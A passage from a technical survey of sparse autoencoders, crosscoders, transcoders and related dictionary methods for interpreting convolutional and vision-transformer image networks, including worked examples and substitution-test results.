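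Olson and colleagues offer a measure that researchers could use to look for splitting and absorption. ImageNet's classes belong to a hierarchy, in which several breeds come under "dog", for example. For each latent, the measure finds the smallest group in the hierarchy that contains every class the latent fires on, and calculates the share of that group's classes that the latent covers. A latent that fires on four of a group's five classes scores 0.8, and the missing class could be a sign of absorption. In layer 36 of DINOv2, which has 40 layers, 90 latents covered every class in a group of two or more.

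Applying this measure to the ResNet SAEs at all three sizes would show whether latents for single classes replace latents for whole groups. A latent that fires on only one class automatically scores 1, so the number of groups with a complete latent would have to be counted separately.

*Archetypal SAE* ran the widest sweep on feature maps, increasing a ConvNeXt dictionary from 512 to 32,000 latents. The standard SAE's latents came no closer to the classifier's class directions as the dictionary grew. The extra latents may represent parts of classes, which would explain this result, but they could also represent textures or backgrounds that don't belong to any one class.

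In medical image segmentation, where a network outlines structures such as organs or tumours, *Med-SegLens* (2026) compared expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32. Smaller dictionaries had less specific latents. Larger ones split features more finely but had a much higher share of dead latents, and *Med-SegLens* reports 16 as the best compromise. Segmentation networks can be convolutional, transformer-based or a mixture, so the best factor may differ for an image classifier. Dead latents could also distort the results of any width sweep. If doubling the dictionary mostly adds dead latents, the number of curve orientations could level off simply because the extra capacity is unused. A sweep on InceptionV1 would therefore need to compare the number of orientations with the number of live latents rather than with dictionary size.

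## Dictionaries trained on several positions, orientations or layers at once

A small example shows how a one-position SAE can miss a pattern that spans several positions. Suppose a layer has two channels, one for dark areas and one for bright areas, and an edge covers two adjacent positions. Two mirror-image edges then produce the same vectors in opposite order:

| | Left position | Right position | Joined vector |
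|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-to-bright edge | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Bright-to-dark edge | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

An SAE with one latent for dark and one for bright reconstructs all four vectors exactly, so its explained variance is 1. Each latent fires once on each edge, and the two edges differ only in where the latents fire. The next layer can easily use this difference with a filter that adds darkness on the left to brightness on the right, which outputs 2 for the first edge and 0 for the second. But no latent represents either edge, and summing the latents over positions gives the same result for both.

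An SAE trained on the joined vectors could give each edge its own latent, with a value of about 1.41. The two separate latents have values that sum to 2, so the L1 penalty is lower for the joint latent. But with two possible vectors per position, there are 4 arrangements over two positions and 512 over a 3 × 3 block, so a dictionary of limited size can cover only the common ones.

A one-position SAE also records a large object separately at every position the object covers. If a patch of fur produces the same vector of length 1 at all nine positions of a 3 × 3 block, the fur latent fires nine times, with values that sum to 9. A latent for the whole block would fire once, with a value of 3. The block latent saves eight firings, but only for patches of that size and shape.

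A similar gap arises between channels when an SAE covers only one branch of an Inception layer, as in Gorton's SAEs for the mixed layers. Suppose two features both produce (1, 0) in the 3 × 3 branch, while in the 5 × 5 branch one produces (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). An SAE on the 3 × 3 branch gives both features the same code. An SAE on the 5 × 5 branch separates them, but its latents contain only half of each feature. Unlike the edge problem, this one has a simple solution. The network already joins the branches' channels at each position, so an SAE can take the joined vector as its input. It is not known how many of InceptionV1's features span several branches.

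### Patterns that can appear anywhere

Image and audio researchers have a method for patterns that extend over several positions. In convolutional dictionary learning, as Ghosh, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Dictionary Learning under Symmetries via Group Representations*, define it, every shifted copy of a dictionary entry is also in the dictionary. The data y are approximated as:

y ≈ a₁ ∗ x₁ + a₂ ∗ x₂ + … + a_q ∗ x_q

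Each aⱼ is a learned pattern, and each xⱼ is a map of strengths that is zero almost everywhere. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which places a copy of the pattern wherever its map is nonzero. On a feature map, a pattern could be a 3 × 3 block of activation vectors. With 1,000 patterns and a 7 × 7 grid, the dictionary would have 49,000 entries but only 1,000 patterns to learn.

The usual SAE is a special case of convolutional dictionary learning, because it applies the same dictionary at every position, with patterns that each cover one position. The general method would therefore add only the ability to use patterns that span several positions. This makes encoding harder, because such a pattern overlaps with shifted copies of itself. Suppose a pattern covers three positions in a row with equal strength, and the activation is 1 at exactly three such positions. One-pass encoding gives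 the correctly placed copy a value of 1.73, but it also gives 1.15 to the copies shifted by one position and 0.58 to those shifted by two. A threshold above 1.15 would remove the shifted copies, but also any real occurrence of the pattern at less than two thirds of this strength. Matching pursuit avoids the problem here because it picks the correct copy first, and subtracting that copy leaves no activation to encode.

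Soh (2020), in *Group Invariant Dictionary Learning*, tested how much it helps to build shifts into dictionary learning. The data were 1,000 vectors of 30 numbers, each vector a sum of a few shifted copies of underlying patterns. Over ten random initialisations, the shift-aware method converged to the true dictionary in about 30 iterations, while ordinary dictionary learning had not reached it after 100. This is a best case, because the data fit the shift-aware method's assumption perfectly. Soh also found that building in a symmetry helps most when there are few data points or when they don't show the full range of transformations. SAE training sets contain millions of vectors, so the benefit for SAEs could be smaller.

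The same idea extends to rotations and other symmetries. With only a few transformations, the dictionary can include every transformed copy of each pattern. This becomes impractical for large sets of transformations and impossible for continuous ones, such as rotation by any angle. Soh therefore learns only the original patterns. For each pattern and data point, Soh computes a matrix that records how strongly the pattern appears and in which transformed versions. A penalty keeps each matrix close to a sum of a few transformations. Ghosh and colleagues extend this approach to rotations in three dimensions.

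Convolutional dictionaries and convolutional networks share a history, but researchers mostly used the dictionaries to build image representations. *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2014) describes a stack of such dictionaries in which each layer encodes the pooled codes of the layer below. It notes that supervised training of whole networks had by then become more popular. Since then, nobody appears to have fitted a dictionary of multi-position patterns to the activations of a trained convolutional classifier.

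The closest example is the K × K encoder of Zhou and colleagues. They trained this SAE on a convolutional version of DINOv3, using a feature map with 16 × 16 positions and 768 channels. They used a million ImageNet images, let 64 latents fire at each position, and trained until the explained variance reached 0.85. This is one of the few convolutional feature maps for which both the number of active latents and the explained variance have been published. Because they fixed the 0.85 in advance, it doesn't show how well the SAE could have done or whether the wider encoder helped.

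Their decoder also reconstructs only one position at a time, which limits what the SAE can learn from the neighbours. In the edge example, a wide encoder could use different latents for "dark with bright on its right" and "dark with bright on its left". But both latents would need the same decoder direction, (1, 0), so separating them would not reduce the reconstruction error. The loss would have to cover both positions to favour a latent for the whole edge.

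### Probes on a game-playing network

Multi-position dictionaries are worthwhile only if networks spread features over several positions. Linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a chosen property from a network's activations, can test this. If a probe given a 3 × 3 block of positions is much more accurate than one given only the central position, the neighbouring positions contain some of the information.

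In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network has three recurrent convolutional layers, each with 32 channels and one position for every square of the 8 × 8 board. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never".

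The 3 × 3 probes did only slightly better than the 1 × 1 probes, although they had nine times as many parameters. When the probes were given the raw board, the larger window helped considerably. The network had therefore already gathered the relevant information from other squares and stored it at the square it applied to. Bush and colleagues also changed the player's route by adding the 1 × 1 probes' directions to the activations at chosen squares, so the network uses this local information.

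This is encouraging for one-position SAEs, because an SAE could also learn the directions that these probes found. But Bush and colleagues chose properties of single squares, which they expected to be local. A planned route spans many squares, so a one-position dictionary would have no entry for it. The result also varies between tasks. In another game, Mini PacMan, 3 × 3 probes predicted direction much better than 1 × 1 probes. Image classifiers may differ again, because they shrink the grid from stage to stage and have no fixed match between positions and objects.

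### The group crosscoder

InceptionV1 detects curves in many orientations, but an ordinary SAE doesn't show when two of its latents respond to rotated versions of the same curve. Gorton (2024) added this information in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* by training a dictionary on mixed3b activations from 32 versions of each image. These were 16 rotations, in steps of 22.5°, and their mirror images.

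For each sampled position, Gorton located the corresponding point in all 32 versions and joined the 32 activation vectors into one long vector x. The encoder receives only the vector from the untransformed image, and the decoder has to predict all 32. Otherwise both have the same form as in an ordinary ReLU SAE. The loss is:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + … + z_M‖d_M‖)

Each dictionary direction dᵢ consists of 32 blocks, one for each version of the image. The penalty multiplies each latent's value by the length of its direction, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions.

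The blocks make it possible to recognise rotated copies. In a simplified case with four rotations, suppose the layer represents a curve as p when upright and as q, r and s after successive quarter turns. A second latent might respond to the curve that looks like q when the image is upright:

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First latent | p | q | r | s |
| Second latent | q | r | s | p |
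| Second latent, shifted by one block | p | q | r | s |

If p, q, r and s are perpendicular, the two latents have a cosine similarity of 0 before the shift and 1 after it. For every pair of latents, Gorton computed this similarity under all 32 transformations and kept the highest value. For mirror images, the comparison also swaps the rotated and reflected halves and reverses the order within one of them, because a flipped image rotates in the opposite direction.

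A two-dimensional map based on these similarities showed distinct clusters, which largely matched families of features that researchers had identified by hand in this layer. Comparing a latent's own blocks with each other also revealed its symmetry. The blocks of curve latents repeated only after a full turn, while those of a line latent repeated after 180°.

Gorton also mapped the latents of an ordinary SAE, this one trained on all of mixed3b's branches. Its map had some structure within families, such as the curves, but less clear boundaries between them. However, the comparison used plain cosine similarity for the ordinary SAE, so two rotated copies of a curve could look unrelated. The first map's clearer clusters might therefore come from the more generous similarity measure and not from a better dictionary. An appendix describes how to check this by recording an ordinary SAE's latents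 on all the transformed images and comparing them under the same shifts. Gorton had worked on this approach before but doesn't report the results.

The paper gives no reconstruction error, L0 or number of latents, so it is unclear how much of the layer the group crosscoder leaves out. A single error score would also be hard to compare with that of an ordinary SAE. The group crosscoder has to predict 31 vectors that its encoder never receives, and the upright activation may not contain enough information to do so, in which case the total error would reflect that missing information as well as any faults in the dictionary. A fairer comparison would use only the error on the block for the untransformed image, although that block is just one of the 32 that the dictionary is trained to reconstruct.

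### One latent for every orientation

A group crosscoder still learns a separate latent for each orientation and matches them up afterwards. Erdogan and Lucic (*Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) instead train one latent to represent a feature in all its orientations. Their SAE returns the activation for the upright image however the input is turned. A separately trained matrix M converts this activation to the input's orientation. For example, applying M twice should give the activation for a half turn.

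This works only if rotating the image changes the activations in a predictable, linear way. In a small convolutional network that compresses an image of simple shapes into a vector of 256 numbers, M explained 99.3% of the variance in the rotated images' activations. Predicting that the activations would stay the same after rotation explained only 17.6%. In a ConvNeXt trained on galaxy images, the figures were 94.2% and 90.8%, so rotation had much less effect on that network's activations.

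On the ConvNeXt, the equivariant SAEs generally reconstructed activations worse than ordinary ones. Some of this extra error may be unavoidable, because even a perfect reconstruction of the upright activation would not recover the roughly 6% of variance that M misses. Yet classifiers trained on the equivariant SAEs' latents sorted galaxies into four types more accurately than those trained on the other SAEs' latents. Of the three training methods that Erdogan and Lucic tried, the one that reconstructed activations best gave the least accurate classifiers. They conclude that reconstruction error is a poor guide to how useful the latents are.

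The galaxy test somewhat favours their method, since a galaxy's type doesn't depend on its orientation. The shapes data included tasks where orientation mattered. With k = 8 and probes limited to one latent, the equivariant SAEs scored about 0.45 on identifying a shape in a given orientation, while ordinary SAEs scored below 0.1. These scores are averages over three networks, only one of them convolutional. The gap may also overstate the benefit, because turning the upright reconstruction back with M requires knowing how far the image was rotated, which an ordinary SAE isn't told. The paper also used group crosscoders as a baseline, but it plots their scores without listing the numbers.

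### Crosscoders across layers

If a feature persists through ten layers, ten separate SAEs will each have to learn it, and nothing connects the ten latents. A crosscoder instead encodes several layers into one shared code. *fmxcoders* (2026), a study of transformers, gives each layer ℓ its own encoder E_ℓ and decoder D_ℓ:

z = S(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + E_L x_L + e)

x̂_ℓ = D_ℓ z + b_ℓ

S is a function that makes the code sparse, such as TopK, and the loss sums the squared errors of all layers. One latent can therefore have a different direction in each layer, and the lengths of these directions show where the feature is strong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says this helps distinguish features that stay the same from those that later layers change. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) also describes a causal version, which predicts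 later layers from earlier ones.

Sharing a code reduces the total number of active latents but can increase the error in each layer. Suppose two layers have 20 active features in common and 10 more each. Two separate SAEs need 30 active latents each, or 60 in total, while a crosscoder needs 40. But if k is 30 for each SAE and for the crosscoder, the SAEs can represent every feature and the crosscoder has to drop 10. To compare them fairly, one would therefore have to state whether k applies to each layer or to all of them together.

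Convolutional networks pose a further problem, because their layers have grids of different sizes. In a transformer, each position has one vector of the same length in every layer. In a ResNet-18, one position of the last stage's 7 × 7 grid corresponds to an 8 × 8 block of positions in the first stage. A crosscoder for all four stages would have to combine the following:

| Stage | Grid | Positions per last-stage position | Channels | Numbers to reconstruct |
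|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 16 | 128 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 4 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 1 | 512 | 512 |

If every activation value had the same variance, the first stage would contribute eight times as much to the loss as the last. Averaging over each block of positions first would avoid this, but it would also erase the arrangement of edges and textures within the block. The problem doesn't arise within a single stage, where residual connections carry features from one residual block to the next much as they do in a transformer.

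### Cross-layer transcoders in vision transformers

A transcoder predicts a component's output from its input, so it can replace that component in the network. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, applied transcoders to the MLPs of two CLIP vision transformers. An MLP is a small network that a transformer layer applies separately at each position, adding the output to its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, the latents of each layer help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With 12 layers, this takes 78 decoder matrices, compared with 12 for ordinary transcoders.

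With 128 active latents per layer and an expansion factor of 16, explained variance was mostly between 0.89 and 0.95. Chatzoudis and colleagues then replaced the MLPs and measured how often CLIP still chose the right class. They did this separately for the patch tokens, which represent parts of the image, and for the class token, an extra vector from which CLIP derives its answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent for ViT-B/32, the model with the larger patches, on 100 ImageNet classes, where the original model scored 80.42%.

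| MLPs replaced | Ordinary transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Class token, all 12 layers | 80.46 | 80.86 |
| All tokens, last 2 layers | 80.74 | 80.58 |
| All tokens, last 5 layers | 80.02 | 80.44 |
| All tokens, last 9 layers | 76.54 | 75.36 |
| All tokens, all 12 layers | 70.10 | 68.90 |

Nearly all of the damage came from the patch tokens. Replacing the MLPs for these tokens alone in all 12 layers lowered accuracy to 68.74%. Patch tokens are also the closest equivalent to positions in a feature map, since a convolutional network has no class token. The good results for the last two layers are only weak evidence that the replacements work for patch tokens. The network doesn't use these tokens after the final MLP, so only their replacement in the second-to-last layer could affect the answer.

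The damage depended strongly on reconstruction quality. ViT-B/16, which divides the image into smaller patches, had an average explained variance of 0.945 on the same images, against 0.900 for ViT-B/32. Replacing everything lowered its accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 11.5 for ViT-B/32. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that smaller patches are easier to reconstruct because each contains less information. If so, the fine grids in the early layers of a convolutional network might also be easier to reconstruct than the coarse grids at the end.

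When cross-layer transcoders replaced all MLPs for all tokens, they were slightly less accurate than ordinary transcoders on all three of the study's datasets. For patch tokens, each layer's own latents accounted for most of its output, which may explain why latents from earlier layers helped so little. For the class token, the contributions were spread over many layers. The main benefit of cross-layer transcoders is that their decoder matrices show which layers contribute to a given output.

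Nobody appears to have published a crosscoder or cross-layer transcoder for several layers of a convolutional image network. Chatzoudis and colleagues knew of no earlier cross-layer transcoders for vision models. A ConvNeXt would be the easiest place to start because, like a transformer block, each of its blocks applies an MLP separately at each position and adds the result to the block's input. Within one stage, researchers could replace these MLPs without aligning different grids. However, the 7 × 7 filter before each MLP would combine the errors of neighbouring positions. A realistic test would therefore have to replace several consecutive blocks at every position, which is the condition in which the vision transformers lost the most accuracy.

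## Substitution tests: what the network loses with the residual

An SAE's residual matters to the network only if later layers use it. The most direct evidence for a convolutional network is in *DUNE* (2026), where Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues replaced the output of one late layer of ConvNeXt V2, an ImageNet classifier, with reconstructions from four types of SAE. Each SAE had eight latents per channel.

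| Replacement | Explained variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 100% | 86.74% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 84.8% | 86.70% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 84.4% | 86.67% |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 84.0% | 86.69% |
| Archetypal SAE | 73.9% | 86.66% |

A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries at once, so its first latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest. Every SAE was set to use about 20 latents per position except the archetypal SAE, which was limited to about 10% of its latents.

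The archetypal SAE missed a quarter of the variance, yet accuracy fell by only 0.08 percentage points, a net decrease of about 40 correctly classified photographs out of 50,000. The residual therefore held almost nothing that this classifier needed to pick the right class. But part of the signal bypassed the SAE, and accuracy measures only some kinds of damage.

### The test and its scores

In a convolutional network, a substitution test usually replaces the activation vectors at all positions of the feature map at once. The simplest score is accuracy after replacement. A more sensitive one is the KL divergence, which compares all the output probabilities. If the original network gives class i a probability pᵢ and the altered network gives it qᵢ, the divergence is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all classes. It is zero only if every probability stays the same.

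Language-model researchers often report "loss recovered" instead. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for language-model SAEs, defines it as:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H is the cross-entropy loss, which for a classifier is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. H_orig is the loss of the original network, H* is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the layer's activations, and H₀ is the loss when those activations are set to zero. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0 means that it is no better than setting the activations to zero.

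The score depends heavily on H₀. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes has a loss of 0.6, which rises to 1.0 with the reconstruction. The typical probability of the correct class has then dropped from 0.55 to 0.37. Three baselines turn this same damage into very different scores:

| Baseline | H₀ | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing makes the network confidently wrong | 20 | 0.98 |
| Zeroing reduces the network to guessing | 6.9 | 0.94 |
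| Each activation replaced by the layer's mean | 1.6 | 0.60 |

Zeroing a layer's activations is destructive because it also removes their constant offset, which later layers depend on. Replacing activations with their mean removes only the differences between inputs. If a residual connection carries earlier information past the layer, the network may still do fairly well without those differences, so the SAE is compared with a much stronger baseline. Gao and colleagues criticised the zero baseline in 2024 after measuring a score of 98% in a language model that had lost much of its ability.

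Scores so close to 1 also make it hard to compare SAEs. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of language models, loss recovered stayed between 0.979 and 0.997 for one type of SAE as L0 rose from about 107 to 1,924.

### How much of the network the test replaces

The convolutional tests in this section each replace a single layer, so every later layer still works as trained and may correct part of the error. When researchers replace several layers, each SAE after the first receives activations that earlier reconstructions have already distorted. If each of 12 replacements spoiled 1% of the answers that were still correct, each would look harmless alone, but together they would spoil 11%. The CLIP transcoders described earlier showed a similar contrast between replacing two MLPs and replacing all 12.

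Even that layer may carry only part of the signal. In ConvNeXt V2, Bağcı and colleagues replaced the output of the last linear layer in the fourth stage. A residual connection adds this output to the block's input, which still reached the classifier unchanged, so their test measures only the damage to that block's contribution. If an SAE were trained on the sum, as in Sharma's study of aircraft, substituting its reconstruction could damage the whole feature map.

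To study one latent, researchers can subtract only that latent's contribution from the true activation and leave the residual in place. This avoids reconstruction error, but it doesn't test what the residual contributes.

A third option is to feed the network only the residual plus the layer's mean, which would directly measure how well the network can classify from what the SAE missed. A high score on the usual test doesn't imply a low score on this one, because the reconstruction and the residual can contain the same information. For example, the reconstruction might preserve 99% of the accuracy while the residual alone preserves 60%. None of the convolutional studies covered here reports this test.

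### Half the variance for seven points

Bağcı and colleagues ran their widest comparison on two vision transformers, replacing the output of a late MLP layer in each. DINOv2-B/14 was trained on images without labels, and the ViT-B/16 was trained with labels and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Replacement | DINOv2: explained variance | DINOv2: accuracy | Supervised ViT: explained variance | Supervised ViT: accuracy |
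|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.3% | 100% | 85.1% |
| Plain SAE (ReLU with L1) | 47.8% | 77.6% | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Semi-NMF | 57.2% | 78.3% | 66.9% | 84.9% |
| Transcoder | 82.2% | 79.7% | 93.5% | 85.1% |
| PCA, 192 directions | 84.2% | 81.8% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Archetypal SAE | 84.8% | 81.3% | 79.8% | 84.9% |
| TopK SAE | 88.6% | 82.2% | 87.0% | 84.9% |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 90.3% | 82.9% | 89.7% | 85.0% |

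On DINOv2, the plain SAE lost more than half of the variance but less than seven points of accuracy. One likely reason accuracy fell so little is that the residual connection carried the output of all earlier layers past the SAE. The paper gives no accuracy with the replaced MLP's output removed, so the MLP's contribution is unknown. The plain SAE would have preserved only a fifth of that contribution if the network still scored 76% without the MLP's output, but nine tenths if it scored 20%.

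Another reason is that accuracy depends only on which class scores highest. The L1 penalty shrinks latents, and an SAE that returned 28% of each activation's distance from the mean would have an explained variance of 1 − 0.72², or 0.48. If a linear classifier read this reconstruction directly, and gave every class the same score at the mean activation, every gap between two class scores would shrink to 28% of its size. The order of the scores would stay the same, so accuracy would not change. With only two classes, a gap of 4 would become 1.12, and the probability of the correct class would fall from 98% to 75%, a KL divergence of 0.21. Shrinkage is unlikely to explain the whole result, since accuracy did fall, but the paper doesn't report the KL divergence for its vision models, which would show how much confidence changed.

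The third reason is that explained variance weights directions by how much the activations vary along them, while a classifier weights them by their effect on its scores. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with a first-order approximation, which multiplies the residual by the classifier's gradient to get the change in the class scores. The damage depends on the residual's direction as well as its size, as with the convolutional filters discussed earlier.

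A dominant direction can make explained variance even less informative. In one vision model, Delisle and Tan found a single direction that held 96% of the variance. Their SAEs left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance outside that direction. When they adjusted 50 neurons so that the direction held only 4% of the variance, the unexplained share rose to 41% of the total variance, but only to 43% of the variance outside the direction. If a classifier ignores such a direction, a low total like 1.3% is weak evidence that the SAE preserves what the classifier uses.

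The table also shows that explained variance doesn't predict accuracy across networks. PCA explained about 84% of the variance in both transformers, but it lowered DINOv2's accuracy by 2.5 points and the supervised ViT's by only 0.1. No replacement lowered accuracy by more than about 0.2 points on either the supervised ViT or ConvNeXt V2. ConvNeXt V2 was also fine-tuned on ImageNet labels, so its small losses may be due more to that training than to convolution. Networks trained to separate these 1,000 classes probably leave wide margins between them, so small errors are less likely to change the predicted class.

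A larger residual also does not always reduce accuracy more within one network. With BatchTopK SAEs on DINOv2, explained variance was 82% at layer 10, 83% at layer 11 and 89% at layer 12, the last layer, while accuracy fell by 0.7, 0.8 and 2.2 points. Later layers may have corrected some of the earlier errors, or the classifier may depend more on the final MLP.

### Damage that average accuracy hides

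The change in accuracy also shows only the net effect of a replacement. If a replacement makes 1,040 correct predictions wrong and 1,000 wrong ones correct, accuracy on 50,000 photographs falls by only 0.08 points, the same drop as with the archetypal SAE on ConvNeXt V2. Counting the changed predictions would distinguish this case from one in which only 40 changed.

An average can also hide severe damage to one class. Substitution tests that show this use older dictionary methods. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020) compared NMF, PCA and clustering on convolutional feature maps. PCA preserved the predictions best but was hard to interpret, and clustering was interpretable but less faithful, so the paper used NMF as a compromise.

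Bhusal and colleagues later tested NMF on ResNet-34, using only images that the network had classified correctly. After they replaced the activations in its penultimate layer with reconstructions from CRAFT, an NMF method from 2023, the network classified only 40% of the train images correctly. If one ImageNet class suffered this loss and the other 999 were unaffected, overall accuracy would fall by 0.06 percentage points. That is a smaller drop than the archetypal SAE caused in ConvNeXt V2.

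Their own method adds the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions to the NMF training loss, and it kept accuracy at 100% for every class tested. The absolute changes in the class probabilities sum to at most √(2 × KL). With a KL of 0.02, that sum is at most 0.2, so no class's probability changes by more than 0.1. However, good predictions are weaker evidence for a dictionary trained to produce them, because it may have learned to preserve the class scores without finding the features that the network uses to compute them.

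A caption depends on many more details than a class label does, so a missing detail is more likely to change it. Bağcı and colleagues also tested LLaVA-OneVision, a transformer-based model that writes image captions. They inserted reconstructions without editing any latents and checked which objects from the original caption were still in the new one. For each image, they set aside one target object and counted the others. With the original activations, 97% of these other objects remained. Matching pursuit kept 95%, BatchTopK 93% and the archetypal SAE 80%. A convolutional network that outlines objects or describes scenes would allow a similar test.

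### A mammogram classifier

*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) reports another substitution test, on Mammo-CLIP, a network trained on mammograms and radiology reports, whose image encoder is the convolutional EfficientNet-B5. Nakka trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the final layer's 2,048-channel vectors, taking each position separately. Nakka then tested whether the network could detect suspicious calcifications or masses from the reconstructions.

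Nakka measured the AUC, the probability that a random image with the finding scores higher than a random one without it. The AUC fell by less than 2% in all four comparisons, which covered both findings and two versions of the network. Nakka had trained the SAE only on the version fine-tuned to detect calcifications, so the dictionary transferred reasonably well to the other. The main text doesn't report explained variance or L0, so the size of the residual is unknown.

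The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if the reconstruction halved every score. The task also needs little information. Nakka kept only the ten latents with the highest average activity for each class, at most 20 of 16,384, and set the others to zero at every position. In several cases this nearly restored the original AUC, so the test can't show much about what the residual contains.

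### Suppressed latents and probes

In ablations on the ConvNeXt aircraft classifier, Sharma encoded the activations, set one latent to zero, decoded the result and ran the rest of the network. To isolate the latent's effect, Sharma compared the output with that of an unedited reconstruction. This comparison subtracts the damage done by the reconstruction itself. The paper reports neither that damage nor the classifier's accuracy after reconstruction, so its results show what single latents contribute but not what the residual contributes.

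Those contributions were small. Suppressing a latent only at its strongest position lowered the correct class's score by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.098 for suppressing it at all 49 positions. This 14-fold difference suggests that most of a latent's influence came from positions where it fired less strongly, since the classifier averages over the grid. The most influential of the eight latents responded to areas near the wings and engines of Boeing 747s, and removing it everywhere lowered the score by 0.237. No prediction changed for any of the 50 images tested with each latent.

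Several latents may carry overlapping evidence, so the effect of removing one can understate how much the network relies on the feature. The control is also weak. Suppressing a latent chosen at random from the 8,192 had almost no effect, but that latent probably wasn't firing on most of these images. A better control would suppress another latent with similar activity on the same image.

The linear classifiers that Olson and colleagues trained on ResNet latents are probes rather than substitution tests, because no part of the ResNet received a reconstruction. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points on a new set of photographs and by 4.1 on artistic renditions, in addition to the losses on ImageNet and sketches described earlier.

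A probe tests whether class information is available in the code, while a substitution test checks whether the existing network can use the reconstruction, so the two can give opposite results. If an SAE shrinks a latent to half its proper value, a probe can compensate by doubling the corresponding weight, but the original network can't because its weights are fixed. A probe can even exceed the original accuracy, as it did on DINOv2, because it learns from labels how to use the latents.

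With SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty, the probes were about as accurate as with the original vectors. When Olson and colleagues skipped the SAE's activation function, which sets negative values to zero, accuracy also improved for the sparsest SAEs. Most of the missing class information therefore seems to be lost when the SAE makes its code sparse, not when it multiplies the activations by the encoder's weights.

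### Splitting channels without leaving a residual

Two methods avoid reconstruction error by dividing a channel's incoming weights among several new units. Before the activation function, a convolutional channel is a weighted sum of the previous layer's channels, so if the new units' weights add up to the original weights, their values add up to the channel's original value.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50. The method uses class labels to find a channel that matters for two classes, then checks which earlier channels activate it for each class. If the two patterns have a cosine similarity below 0.5, the method splits the channel. Channel 1660, for instance, responded to digital clocks and to cauliflowers, and its two patterns had a similarity of 0.47.

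The method then builds three channels. The clock channel keeps all incoming weights except those that mainly serve cauliflowers, and the cauliflower channel does the reverse. Both keep the shared weights, so a remainder channel containing only the shared weights has to be subtracted once. DUNE, the method that gives Bağcı and colleagues' paper its name, divides the shared weights equally instead and needs no remainder. Suppose the original channel computes 2u₁ + 3u₂ + u₃, where u₁ mainly serves clocks, u₂ cauliflowers and u₃ both:

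| Unit | Formula | Clock image (u = 2, 0, 1) | Cauliflower image (u = 0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original channel | 2u₁ + 3u₂ + u₃ | 5 | 4 |
| 2025 method: clock channel | 2u₁ + u₃ | 5 | 1 |
| 2025 method: cauliflower channel | 3u₂ + u₃ | 1 | 4 |
| 2025 method: remainder, subtracted | u₃ | 1 | 1 |
| DUNE: clock subunit | 2u₁ + 0.5u₃ | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| DUNE: cauliflower subunit | 3u₂ + 0.5u₃ | 0.5 | 3.5 |

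In the ResNet-50, the split worked well on the classes that defined it. On images of the first class, the first new channel had on average 114% of the original channel's activation and the second had −9%. On images of the second class, the figures were −21% and 125%. The remainder channel stayed close to zero, so Hesse and colleagues argue that it may not need an explanation. But they measured it only on images of the two classes. On images of the other 998 classes, the remainder and both new channels could be active for reasons no one has examined.

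DUNE finds the groups without labels:

1. For one channel, collect the positions in many images where it is most active.
2. At each of these positions, multiply each incoming weight by the activation it applies to. This gives a vector of contributions, which DUNE scales to length 1.
3. Cluster these vectors with an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself, and create one subunit per cluster.
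4. Give each incoming weight to the cluster, or small group of clusters, in which it clearly contributes most. If there is no clear winner, divide it equally among all subunits.
5. Add up the subunits to restore the original channel.

For ConvNeXt V2, step 1 used 500,000 positions per channel, about a fifth of those sampled. DUNE produced an average of 7.6 subunits per channel, and accuracy stayed at 86.74%.

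### Whether exact splitting solves the problem

DUNE removes the reconstruction error, but this is not evidence that its subunits match the network's features, because any division of the weights also gives an exact reconstruction. Bağcı and colleagues also split DINOv2's units at random, which preserves the function just as well. PCA is also exact when it keeps all 768 directions. To compare the units, they measured how well the presence of a single concept predicts a unit's activation on new images, as a correlation multiplied by 100. The original DINOv2 units scored 10.5, the random split 13.4, full PCA 9.1 and DUNE 34.1. DUNE's clustering therefore found real structure in DINOv2.

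Imperfect reconstructions have the same limitation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance in synthetic activations with known features while recovering almost none of those features.

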